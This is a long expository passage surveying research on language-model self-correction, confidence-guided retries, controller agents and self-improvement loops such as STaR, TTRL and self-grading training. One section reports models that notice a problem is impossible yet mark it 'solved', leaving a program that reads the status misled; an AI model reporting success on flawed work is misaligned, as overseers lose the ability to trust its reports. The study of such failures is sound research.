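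Kumar and colleagues used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Their method, SCoRe, has the model revise answers it produces during training and rewards it when the result is right. If the reward depends only on right answers, the model can earn it by improving its first attempts and not revising them. SCoRe therefore begins by training the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would produce. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one.

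In one problem, n leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7, and the task is to find the remainder when (n + 2)(n + 4)(n + 6) is divided by 7. The trained model first multiplied 4, 6 and 8 to get 192, but wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7. This gave a product of 24 and the correct remainder, 3.

Before training, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points; after training, it raised accuracy by 4.4 points. Most of the improvement came from leaving right answers alone. The original model changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8% of all problems, compared with 1.4% for the trained model. The share of wrong answers corrected rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. The model revised its test answers without outside feedback, but it had learned when to revise from rewards based on the right answers.

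### Whether "wait, let me check" changes the answer

Developers later rewarded models for the final answer at the end of a long chain of thought, and these reasoning models often stop to check their work without being asked. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined how often these checks change anything. They took 3,427 solutions to maths problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where the model reached a possible answer. They counted all text after the first possible answer as reflection.

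More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflections made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Training on examples with more reflection made models more accurate. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off at either the first or the sixth possible answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on the longer solutions were about four points more accurate on average. Nearly all of that improvement came from more accurate first answers, and better correction afterwards added only 0.3 points. The models may have learned from seeing several ways to solve the same problem.

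These results don't conflict with R1's recovery from planted errors, because Kang and colleagues counted a correction only if the model had already reached an answer. If it caught a mistake before then, the correction helped make its first answer right.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of approach in the middle of a solution. They studied more than a million outputs, mostly from small Qwen and Llama models, and found such changes in about 6%. On maths problems, the smallest model was right 14% of the time when it changed approach and 33% of the time when it didn't. Hard problems probably lead to more changes, but a disadvantage of about eight percentage points remained after allowing for differences between problems. This doesn't show that the changes did harm, since a model may change approach because the solution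 is already going badly.

When the researchers told the same model to reconsider every answer, its accuracy on maths problems rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. It corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, so it gained because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started at 80% accuracy would have dropped to about 66%. The gains were larger where the model's word probabilities had shown the most uncertainty, so using that uncertainty to choose which answers to reconsider could make revision more useful.

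### How well newer models revise their answers

In June 2026, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested five newer models in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* One task was *satisfiability*, which means choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition on a list holds. As with Sudoku, a solution is easy to check. They also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a varied set of reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge. The table shows repair and spoil rates for three of the models, calculated from the published results.

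| Task and model | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Satisfiability, DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| Satisfiability, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reasoning with open answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Reasoning with open answers, DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
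| Reasoning with open answers, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Expert questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Expert questions, DeepSeek V3.1 | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

Accuracy rose in every row, so the losses that Huang and colleagues found in 2023 no longer hold for models in general. Gemini 3 Pro, which was already 81% accurate on the reasoning problems, replaced hardly any of its right answers with wrong ones, but it corrected only about one in eleven of its mistakes. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already have corrected what it can while reasoning.

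The gains on the expert questions are much weaker evidence of self-correction. DeepSeek changed most of its right answers to wrong ones and still improved, because so few of its first answers were right. If every question had five options, discarding the first answer and picking another at random would have given an accuracy of 21.6%, slightly better than DeepSeek's 20.0%.

Revision can also make answers worse on tasks where no answer is clearly right. In Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue for several target words, Claude Haiku changed its first clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, but only the two Gemini models' gains were statistically significant.

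Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with spending the same computation on several independent answers, an omission Huang and colleagues had criticized in earlier work. Some of the gains may therefore come from the extra computation. The satisfiability results are harder to explain that way. A model that just solved each puzzle again would probably have gotten some wrong that it had first gotten right, but Haiku kept all its right answers and corrected three-quarters of its wrong ones. It seems to have been able to tell which answers needed changing, at least on these puzzles.

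## Does a model act on what it notices about its own work?

Claude Haiku repaired most of its wrong puzzle answers and kept all its right ones after researchers told it to look again. An agent working alone has to decide for itself whether to look again, and correctly suspecting that a patch is wrong doesn't help if the agent submits it anyway.

### Noticing a flaw but reporting success

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem Yet Still Report It*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other differed by a single fact that made the situation it described impossible. The models had to mark each problem as "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

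One problem describes a beam lying on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down. The loads on the beam make its left end rise by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that the left end has moved down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Three other models marked the problem as solved, each for a different reason:

- *Noted*: the model states the flaw but still reports the problem as solved. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside, and gave the answer for a beam whose end lifts.
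- *Misjudged*: the model makes a check that should reveal the flaw, but draws the wrong conclusion. Claude Sonnet 5 took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.
- *Unexamined*: the model neither checks for the flaw nor mentions it. Claude Haiku 4.5 built its answer on the false reading.

The table shows how four of the models handled the 30 impossible problems.

| Model | Rejected | Noted | Misjudged | Unexamined |
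|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

The three newer models failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems (13%), but they stated the flaw in all 12 replies. In 11 of them, they answered a corrected version of the problem. Opus 4.8 also stated the flaw in eight replies, but five of those still gave numbers for a situation that couldn't exist. Weaker models mostly failed at an earlier stage. Sonnet 5 misjudged 14 of the flaws, and Haiku 4.5 left 21 unexamined.

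Being good at solving problems didn't guarantee that a model would reject impossible ones. Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems and GPT-5.5 solved 16, yet GPT-5.5 rejected 28 of the 30 impossible problems.

The 12 noted replies are only partly failures of control. Eight of them concern the beam, where an engineer might reasonably ignore one bad reading. A model that ignores the reading and explains why has acted on what it noticed, and anyone who reads the whole reply will see the correction. But a program that reads only the status will record the problem as solved. In five of the 11 corrected answers, the explanation appeared only in the ordinary text, outside the structured part that a program would normally read.

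"Cannot solve" is also an odd label for a problem the model has just corrected and solved. Yang and Wang retested four Claude models with "flawed" as the alternative to "solved" and asked them to name the defect and give a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 in a run of the original version at the same time. Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. The better label can't fully explain this, because in its first run Opus 4.8 hadn't mentioned most of the flaws in the problems it failed to reject. The request to name a defect probably also made it look for one. But two models solved fewer valid problems in the new format. Opus 4.8 solved 19 instead of 24, and Sonnet 5.5 solved 25 instead of 29.

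A single model's rate can also vary between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or its behaviour varies that much.

### Knowing a weakness without avoiding it

An agent can also fail to act on what it knows about its abilities. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight areas, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social situations. An area counted as weak for a model if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The models then received two-part tasks, with each part from a different area. They could answer a part themselves, use a tool or pass it on for review.

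A *confident failure* occurs when a model answers a part from a weak area by itself and gets it wrong:

confident failure rate = weak-area parts answered alone and wrongly / all weak-area parts

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| The model saw only the task | 0.600 |
| It also saw its own scores in each area | 0.605 |
| It saw its scores and an instruction to act on them | 0.514 |
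| An outside rule used the scores to decide for it | 0.143 |

Wang concludes that models partly know where they are weak but don't act on it because they lack control. The second row is the best evidence for this. The models received the information that good monitoring would have given them, and it made no significant difference. However, they may not have realised they were supposed to use it, since adding an instruction did lower the rate significantly.

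The drop to 0.143 is less informative, because the rule made it almost inevitable. A part that the model passes on can't be a confident failure, so passing on everything would bring the rate to zero. In the 11 models for which Wang gives full figures, the rule raised the share of parts passed on from 10.2% to 54.3%, while the share that the models answered correctly themselves fell from 32.4% to 21.0%. The benefit therefore depends on who receives the parts that are passed on. If the recipient were right only half the time, the whole system's success rate would rise from 37% to 47%.

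The rule also wasn't very selective. Of the parts the rule passed on, the model would have got 61.3% wrong. Without the rule, the 11 models got about 57% of all parts wrong, so choosing parts at random would have done nearly as well.

The models' own confidence was no better a guide. In a further analysis, Wang passed on the 48.4% of parts about which the models were least confident, which cut confident failures by 49.8%. Passing on the same share at random would have cut them by about 48%. The models' confidence seems to have carried very little information about which parts they would get wrong. So the experiment shows that models made poor use of scores that someone else had measured, but it gives much weaker evidence that they had self-knowledge and didn't use it.

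### Asking for a judgement before and after each attempt

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* provides better evidence that such knowledge exists. Nine models rated their confidence before and after attempting 100 problems. They were generally more accurate when they were more confident, but low confidence didn't consistently lead them to reason for longer. The Claude models often wrote less on problems they rated with high confidence, while several open models wrote more.

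The researchers built a harness that makes these ratings affect what happens next:

1. Before solving a problem, the model rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it feels that it knows the answer. It isn't allowed to start working on the problem.
2. The model solves the problem, rates its confidence in the answer, and gives a reason for the rating.
3. A fixed rule combines the two ratings and decides whether to trust the answer or try again. On a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, ratings and reasons, but not the earlier working, which might lead it to repeat a mistake.
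4. If there are several attempts, a fresh copy of the model chooses one of them without seeing any of the ratings.

The model supplies the ratings, and a rule interprets them. The researchers fitted this rule to each model using 100 separate problems with known answers, because some models are more overconfident than others.

They hid the ratings from the final judge because a model's confidence hardly varied between attempts at the same problem. The typical spread was 0.048, compared with 0.270 across different problems. Like the agents that could tell easy household chores from hard ones, the model had some idea which problems it would get wrong but much less idea which of its attempts was best.

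With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning. It averaged 2.4 attempts per problem and raised the cost per problem from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model settle on a final answer gave 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42 per problem.

The gains came from problems where the model's confidence was low after the first attempt. Accuracy on these rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on high-confidence problems fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. The harness may not work as well with other models, since Sonnet 4.6 was the only one of the nine whose ratings met all the researchers' standards for calibration and discrimination.

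### Separating the controller from the workers

On a long task, an agent must decide whether to try again, and may also need to choose which of several half-finished solutions to develop, check or abandon. In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) assign these decisions to a separate *controller*, while *workers* do the task. Each worker is either a single model call or a coding agent with tools.

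Their Meta-Reasoning Agent repeats four stages. If it were fixing a bug, they might go like this:

- *Assess*: the controller reads the workers' latest results and updates a short summary. It might record that a patch passes its own test but that the cause of the bug is still unclear.
- *Propose*: it lists possible next steps, such as checking the patch, switching to the read-first method or starting again. It doesn't see the remaining budget at this stage, so a good but expensive idea can still make the list.
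- *Evaluate*: it chooses the step that seems most worthwhile given the remaining budget.
- *Dispatch*: it writes instructions for the workers and decides which earlier results they should see. It can also end the run by submitting a result that already exists.

Each stage can use several model calls, which count toward the same budget as the workers' calls. The controller carries only its summary from one cycle to the next, but it can look up the workers' full results.

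Dahal and colleagues compared this design with a Direct Control Agent, which chooses each action in a single call after reading the whole history of the run. Both agents used the same models and workers, and could make up to 100 calls per problem on the first three benchmarks below and 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program without seeing its code. Each cell gives the Direct Control Agent's score, then the Meta-Reasoning Agent's.

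| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs (IMO ProofBench-Advanced) | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| Long chains of reasoning (LongCoT-mini) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| Rebuilding programs (ProgramBench) | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

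The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, and its average gain on each benchmark was between 3.6 and 4.2 points. Individual gains ranged from 0.4 to 9.2 points. The smallest could easily be due to chance, especially on the proofs, which had only 30 problems.

Deliberation can lower a model's score when its budget is small. When Opus 4.8 was limited to 400 calls on ProgramBench, the Meta-Reasoning Agent scored 56.6%, compared with 62.7% for direct control. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also did worse than direct control on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini, where a sample of its runs suggested that further checking had led it to abandon correct answers.

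A higher score can come from finding more correct answers or from choosing better among the answers found. Dahal and colleagues use *coverage* to mean the share of runs in which a correct answer appears, which is the score a perfect selector would achieve. The Meta-Reasoning Agent improved coverage in most settings. With Gemini, coverage rose by 20 percentage points on the proofs and 10 on LongCoT-mini.

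To measure choice, they use the *frontier selection gain*. It compares the submitted answer with a random pick from the *frontier*, the final results at the end of the longest chains of work. Suppose a run ends with four such results and only one is correct. A random pick would be right 25% of the time, so an agent that submits the correct one gains 75 points, and an agent that submits a wrong one loses 25. The measure averages these differences over all runs in which a correct answer appeared somewhere:

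frontier selection gain = average of (1 if the submitted answer is correct, otherwise 0) − (share of the frontier that is correct)

With GPT-5.5 on the grid puzzles, the Meta-Reasoning Agent gained 11 points over a random pick, and direct control gained 3. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also chose better than direct control with Opus on the grid puzzles and with GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini. But on LongCoT-mini the two were about equal with Opus, and direct control was slightly better with Gemini. So separating the controller from the workers helped more consistently with finding correct answers than with choosing them.

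### Unused knowledge or extra computation?

Both designs improve results without retraining the model. One explanation is that the model could already detect when its work was poor and only needed a system that acted on those judgments. Another is that more attempts, better notes and repeated checking would help even if the model had no self-knowledge. The comparisons differ in how well they separate these explanations.

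| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Models with and without their own scores | Models, tasks and available actions | Information about the model's abilities |
| Retrying by confidence or at random | Model and average number of attempts | Which problems got more attempts |
| Meta-Reasoning Agent or direct control | Models, workers and maximum number of calls | Stages, summary, access to memory and number of calls used |

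The comparison with random retries is the most direct test of whether a model's own confidence helps. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* reports this comparison on 100 problems. A single attempt reached 44.0%, random retries reached 45.7%, and the full harness, which uses confidence to decide when to retry, reached 47.0%. Random retries alone therefore produced more than half of the gain. The remaining 1.3 points could easily be chance, and measuring such a small difference reliably would take thousands of problems.

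The model's ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the harness used them to avoid unnecessary attempts. When it stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when it stopped at random. But recognising a wrong answer improves accuracy only if another attempt produces a right one and the final judge picks it. On these problems, even a perfect choice among four attempts would have reached only 53.0% accuracy.

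In the larger test, the harness beat the method that made four attempts at every problem, so the number of attempts can't explain its whole advantage. But the harness also showed the model its earlier answers and doubts and told it to try a different approach, which may have helped as much as good decisions about when to retry.

It is harder to tell what caused the Meta-Reasoning Agent's results, because the design changes several things at once and Dahal and colleagues didn't test the stages, the summary and the access to memory separately. The agents also used very different shares of the same maximum budget. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls. The Meta-Reasoning Agent used between 89% and 101% of the budget, depending on the model. It could exceed 100% because workers that had already started could run slightly over the limit.

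The 7.8-point gain for GPT-5.5 is therefore the difference in score between an agent that stopped early and one that kept going. Deciding whether to continue is part of control, so the comparison isn't unfair, but telling the direct agent not to stop might have produced some of the same gain. More calls don't always raise the score much. With Opus 4.8, direct control's score rose only from 62.7% to 65.3% as its budget grew and its calls increased from 376 to 768.

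The controller's judgements suggest that the extra process sometimes produces knowledge the workers never had, rather than only acting on what they noticed. With Gemini on the proofs, workers' confidence in their own results had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, so they had noticed very little. The controller's verdicts on those results reached 0.88. The controller was also Gemini, but it judged the work in a separate call after reading the finished proof. The gap in AUROC was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus.

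Control can also work with a rough first judgement if something outside the model corrects it. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe agents that reread a whole project before changing one icon on a web page. Their alternative agent estimates how much of the project a task involves, tries the smallest plan that might work, and looks at more files only if a check of the result fails. A poor estimate therefore only adds some work. In a simulator with 121 editing tasks, this agent completed every task, matching the most successful of the more cautious agents at 85% lower cost. The simulator assumes that an agent can make any edit once it has the right files, so the result concerns wasted effort, not skill.

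## Can a system improve without judging its own strategies?

If an external check can correct a model's poor judgement, it might also replace that judgement. In several kinds of improvement loop, the model produces attempts, something else scores them, and the model is not asked to evaluate its own methods.

### Keeping the attempts that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built an early loop of this kind around GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The name is short for Self-Taught Reasoner, and the loop has four steps:

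1. The model sees a few worked examples, then attempts every question in a training set, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
2. A program compares the answers with the correct ones and discards every attempt that got the answer wrong.
3. The researchers train the original model on the attempts that remain, including the reasoning.
4. The newly trained model attempts the questions again, and the loop repeats until accuracy stops rising.

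On CommonsenseQA, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%. Training it to give the correct answers directly, with no reasoning, reached only 60.0%.

The model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong, because the loop discards those attempts. Zelikman and colleagues therefore added a second try. They gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and left the hint out of the training example. This raised accuracy to 72.5%, about the same as a version of GPT-3 thirty times larger that had been trained on the answers.

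The program checks only the final answer, so it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. On a question with five options, a random guess is right one time in five. Some of the reasoning it kept merely asserted that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it. When the researchers sampled more varied attempts, more right answers came from wrong reasoning, and the trained models performed worse.

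Even so, a filter this crude can change which strategies a model uses. Suppose the bug-fixing agent uses test-first and read-first equally often, and they fix 60% and 50% of bugs. Out of 100 attempts with each, 60 and 50 succeed. An agent that learns to imitate the successes will then use test-first 55% of the time (60 out of 110). If training reproduces the mix exactly, each round multiplies the odds of using test-first by the same amount:

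odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (60% / 50%)ⁿ

After ten rounds, the agent uses test-first 86% of the time. It has never compared the two methods, and it doesn't need names for them.

The same filter could teach the agent when to use each method. In the earlier example, test-first fixes 80% of reproducible bugs and 30% of the others, while read-first fixes half of each. After five rounds, the agent would choose the better method more than 90% of the time on both kinds of bug and fix about 66% of bugs overall, close to the 68% that perfect choices would give. The network must tell the two kinds of bug apart, but it doesn't have to explain the difference or predict whether it will succeed. The agent ends up with conditional knowledge in a functional sense, but it gains that knowledge by improving and doesn't need it beforehand.

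### Rewards from a checker, and programs that compete

Reinforcement learning can use the same kind of check. The reward is 1 if a program marks the answer correct and 0 if it doesn't, and the model is trained to raise its average reward. Zelikman and colleagues show that STaR approximates this kind of training. Each training step makes the rewarded attempts more probable, and attempts with zero reward have no effect on the step, as if they had been filtered out. Later methods also make attempts less probable if they score below the model's average on that problem.

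In *program evolution*, a language model proposes edits to a program, a computer runs and scores each edited version, and the best versions become the starting points for more edits. Suppose the program plans delivery routes and its score is the total distance. The model might suggest visiting the farthest address first and give a poor reason for it, but the edit is still kept if it makes the routes shorter. The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this approach to an agent's own code.

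If a program gets the same score every time it runs, selection also avoids the noise that made it hard to choose between skills on Terminal-Bench. Selection can work even when most proposals are bad, as long as testing is fast. If one edit in 200 helps, blind testing finds an improvement about every three minutes when each test takes a second, but needs more than six months when each test takes a day. An agent that could guess which edits would help would save most of that time.

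STaR clearly shows that a system can improve at least somewhat without being able to describe, predict or rank its own strategies. The process still depends on human judgement, because people wrote the correct answers and chose what to measure.

### The habits a model starts with

The same reward can improve one model much more than another. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B on Countdown, a game in which players combine a set of numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game. After 250 steps of identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

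Before training, Qwen's reasoning already contained more of four habits:

- *Verification*: checking a result against what the problem requires.
- *Backtracking*: dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- *Subgoal setting*: aiming for an intermediate result first.
- *Backward chaining*: working back from the target.

To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues gave Llama a small amount of extra training before reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the training examples, which showed chosen combinations of the habits. One control set contained no reasoning, and the other contained meaningless filler of the same length as the full examples.

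| Llama's extra training | Result on Countdown after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning or filler | About 30% to 35% |
| All four habits, mostly with correct solutions | Similar to Qwen |
| All four habits, with only wrong solutions | Same as with correct solutions |

The filler shows that longer answers alone don't explain the improvement. The examples with wrong solutions show that Llama could improve without examples of successful play, but it had to start with a way of searching that the reward could strengthen.

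During reinforcement learning, the reward also changed how often the model used each habit, without the model comparing them. When the examples contained all four habits, backtracking and verification became more common, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But subgoal setting or backward chaining lasted when the examples paired it only with backtracking.

Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result without Countdown examples. They trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of rewritten mathematical text rich in the four habits, and it then improved about as much as Qwen. The same amount of text with few of the habits helped little. Both experiments used one game and two small models, so the useful habits may differ in other kinds of work.

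Verification and backtracking count as monitoring and control in Nelson and Narens's sense. A model that writes "8 × 35 is 280, which is too high" and tries something else has judged a number, though not a strategy, and acted on the result. The experiment did not require Llama to know whether working backwards suits Countdown better than trial and error, or how often it would succeed.

Later in training, Qwen even stopped putting its checks into words and tried one combination after another, without comment, until one worked. The network must still have detected in some way that it had reached the target.

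The habits also weren't strictly necessary for improvement, since Llama improved without them, though much less. Gandhi and colleagues argue only that a model needs such habits to make good use of longer reasoning.

### Learning from the most common answer

These loops all depend on an answer key or a test. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues suggested that a model's most common answer might stand in for the correct one. In *TTRL* (short for "test-time reinforcement learning"), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this by training a model on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 64 times, and a program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it.

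Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average across four question sets rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Other model families gained less. Llama 3.1 8B's average rose from 26.8% to 35.0%, and Mistral-Nemo's accuracy on AIME fell from 0.8% to zero.

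This loop doesn't require the model to judge its answers either. A few lines of code can count how many answers agree, and that agreement serves as a rough measure of confidence.

Voting works only when the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With 64 attempts, the right answer wins the vote more than four times in five, and training makes it more common. If the percentages are reversed, the wrong answer usually wins and training reinforces it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this self-reinforcing error and finds that checking answers with outside tools can stop it. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the right answer to a complex problem is often not the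 most common one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says researchers still lack a general account of when the votes are reliable.

### Sharpening

A model can learn from its own answers even though they contain no information that it didn't already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain this as *sharpening*, in which training makes the model more likely to produce the responses it already rates highly.

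They describe the ratings with a *self-reward*, a score calculated from the model alone. It could be the model's verdict as a judge, but the simplest version is the probability that the model assigns to the whole response. A sharpened model gives approximately the response with the highest self-reward:

sharpened response ≈ the response *y* that maximises self-reward(*y*)

A model can miss its most probable response because it writes one word at a time. Suppose it starts with "So" 60% of the time, followed by one of six equally likely continuations, and with "Let" 40% of the time, always followed by the same continuation. Always choosing the most likely next word produces a response with a probability of 10%, while the response that starts with "Let" has a probability of 40%. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can require an enormous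 search.

One way to sharpen a model is to sample many responses to each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and train on it. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If the self-reward is the logarithm of a response's probability, the ideal result has a simple form:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the model's probabilities are squared and rescaled to add up to 100%. Three responses with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% end up at 66%, 24% and 11%, whether the first response is right or wrong.

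Sharpening therefore helps only if the self-reward tends to be higher for better responses, which is often the case. Phi-3.5-Mini assigned noticeably higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones on competition maths, and choosing the most probable of 50 responses often improved accuracy across seven models and six tasks. The original model also has to produce good responses reasonably often, a property Huang, Block and colleagues call *coverage*. They prove that methods relying on ordinary sampling from the original model need enough coverage to succeed, although deliberate exploration during training can overcome this limit.

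### Where a self-grading loop stalls

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) measured how nearly a closed loop can match training with the correct answers. They used puzzles in which everyone is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. Suppose Ann says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knights". If Ben were telling the truth, Ann would be a knight who had lied, so Ben must be a knave. Ann told the truth about him, so she is a knight. Puzzles with more people are harder.

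Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters. Each model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and checked each solution 16 times. A solution counted as right if enough checks accepted it and as wrong if enough rejected it. Solutions that met neither threshold were dropped. Training then made the accepted solutions more probable relative to the rejected ones. In a second version, the model also revised its solutions using its own criticism. The models were trained on puzzles with two or three people and tested on puzzles with up to eight.

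| Model | Before | Trained on its own checks | Trained on its own revisions | Trained with the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

The largest model did nearly as well as when it was trained with the correct answers, while the smallest gained almost nothing. The third column slightly overstates the results, because it gives the best of four rules for how many checks must agree. The other three rules made the 1B model worse, and a loop without correct answers would have no way to identify the best rule.

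Repeating the loop helped less each time. The 4B model's accuracy was 40.7% after the first round, 43.3% after the second and 44.1% after the third. When Qi and colleagues used the correct answers in the third round instead of the model's judgments, accuracy rose to 52.6%. The model evidently could have learned more from the puzzles, but its own judgments weren't reliable enough for that.

The models judged 50 right solutions and 50 wrong ones. The 4B model accepted 26 right solutions and 21 wrong ones. The 1B model accepted 16 and 15, so its verdicts barely separated right from wrong. After a round of training, the 4B model accepted 31 right solutions and only 9 wrong ones, so it had become a better judge without being trained to judge. It still rejected 19 right solutions that could have served as good examples.

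Weak checking does more harm when the model revises, because it rewrites right solutions that it mistakes for wrong ones. In a sample of 100 puzzles, one revision by the 4B model repaired 27 of 41 wrong solutions and spoiled 12 of 59 right ones, a net gain of 15. The 1B model spoiled nearly as many as it repaired. Mistaken verdicts can also mislead training, because the method creates a training example when the model rejects its first solution and accepts the revision. If both verdicts are mistaken, the model learns to prefer a wrong solution to a right one.

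The results also fit the sharpening account. After three rounds, the 4B model's accuracy on a single attempt had risen by 13 percentage points, but the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was right had risen only from 78.0% to 78.8%. The model had become more likely to give answers it could already reach. Qi and colleagues don't report the 32-attempt figure for the models trained with correct answers, so it isn't clear that those models learned to solve more puzzles either.

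The gap between the two kinds of training varies a lot. Qwen2.5-7B gained only about 2 points from its own verdicts on the same puzzles, compared with 13 from the correct answers. On more varied reasoning problems, most of Gemma 4B's gains were under 3 points, and doubling the training examples to 40,000 added little. But *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports a much smaller gap with two newer Gemma 4 models and a different method. Training on self-generated data gave the smaller model 88% of the gain that a similar method achieved with reference solutions. When the models could reason before answering, the two methods did about equally well.

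### A loop that grades its own research

A research report has no answer key, and two reports never match closely enough to select an answer by vote. So in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one model, Qwen3.6-27B, do the work, judge it and decide how to work better. Here the model does rank its own strategies, which are written *workflows* that divide a task among several copies of the model and specify what each copy should report back.

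The model carries out a task with one workflow, compares the result with its best so far, and writes a new workflow based on the comparison. After this search, it performs each task 18 times with the best workflow it found and ranks the results in a tournament. The researchers then train the model on the top 15 runs with the workflow removed from the instructions, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how. They ran this cycle twice, using eight programming and research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy.

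GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which played no part in the loop, compared the trained models' work with the original's on three new tasks. They preferred the trained model 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. Qwen's agreement with their verdicts also rose from 73% to 93%. However, these are still language models' opinions, and a model can learn to produce work that other models like.

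| Benchmark | Original | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers (MLR-Bench), score out of 10 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| Papers delivered | 31 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Average score of delivered papers | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| Research reports (AstaBench), share of requirements met | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| Reports delivered | 60 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
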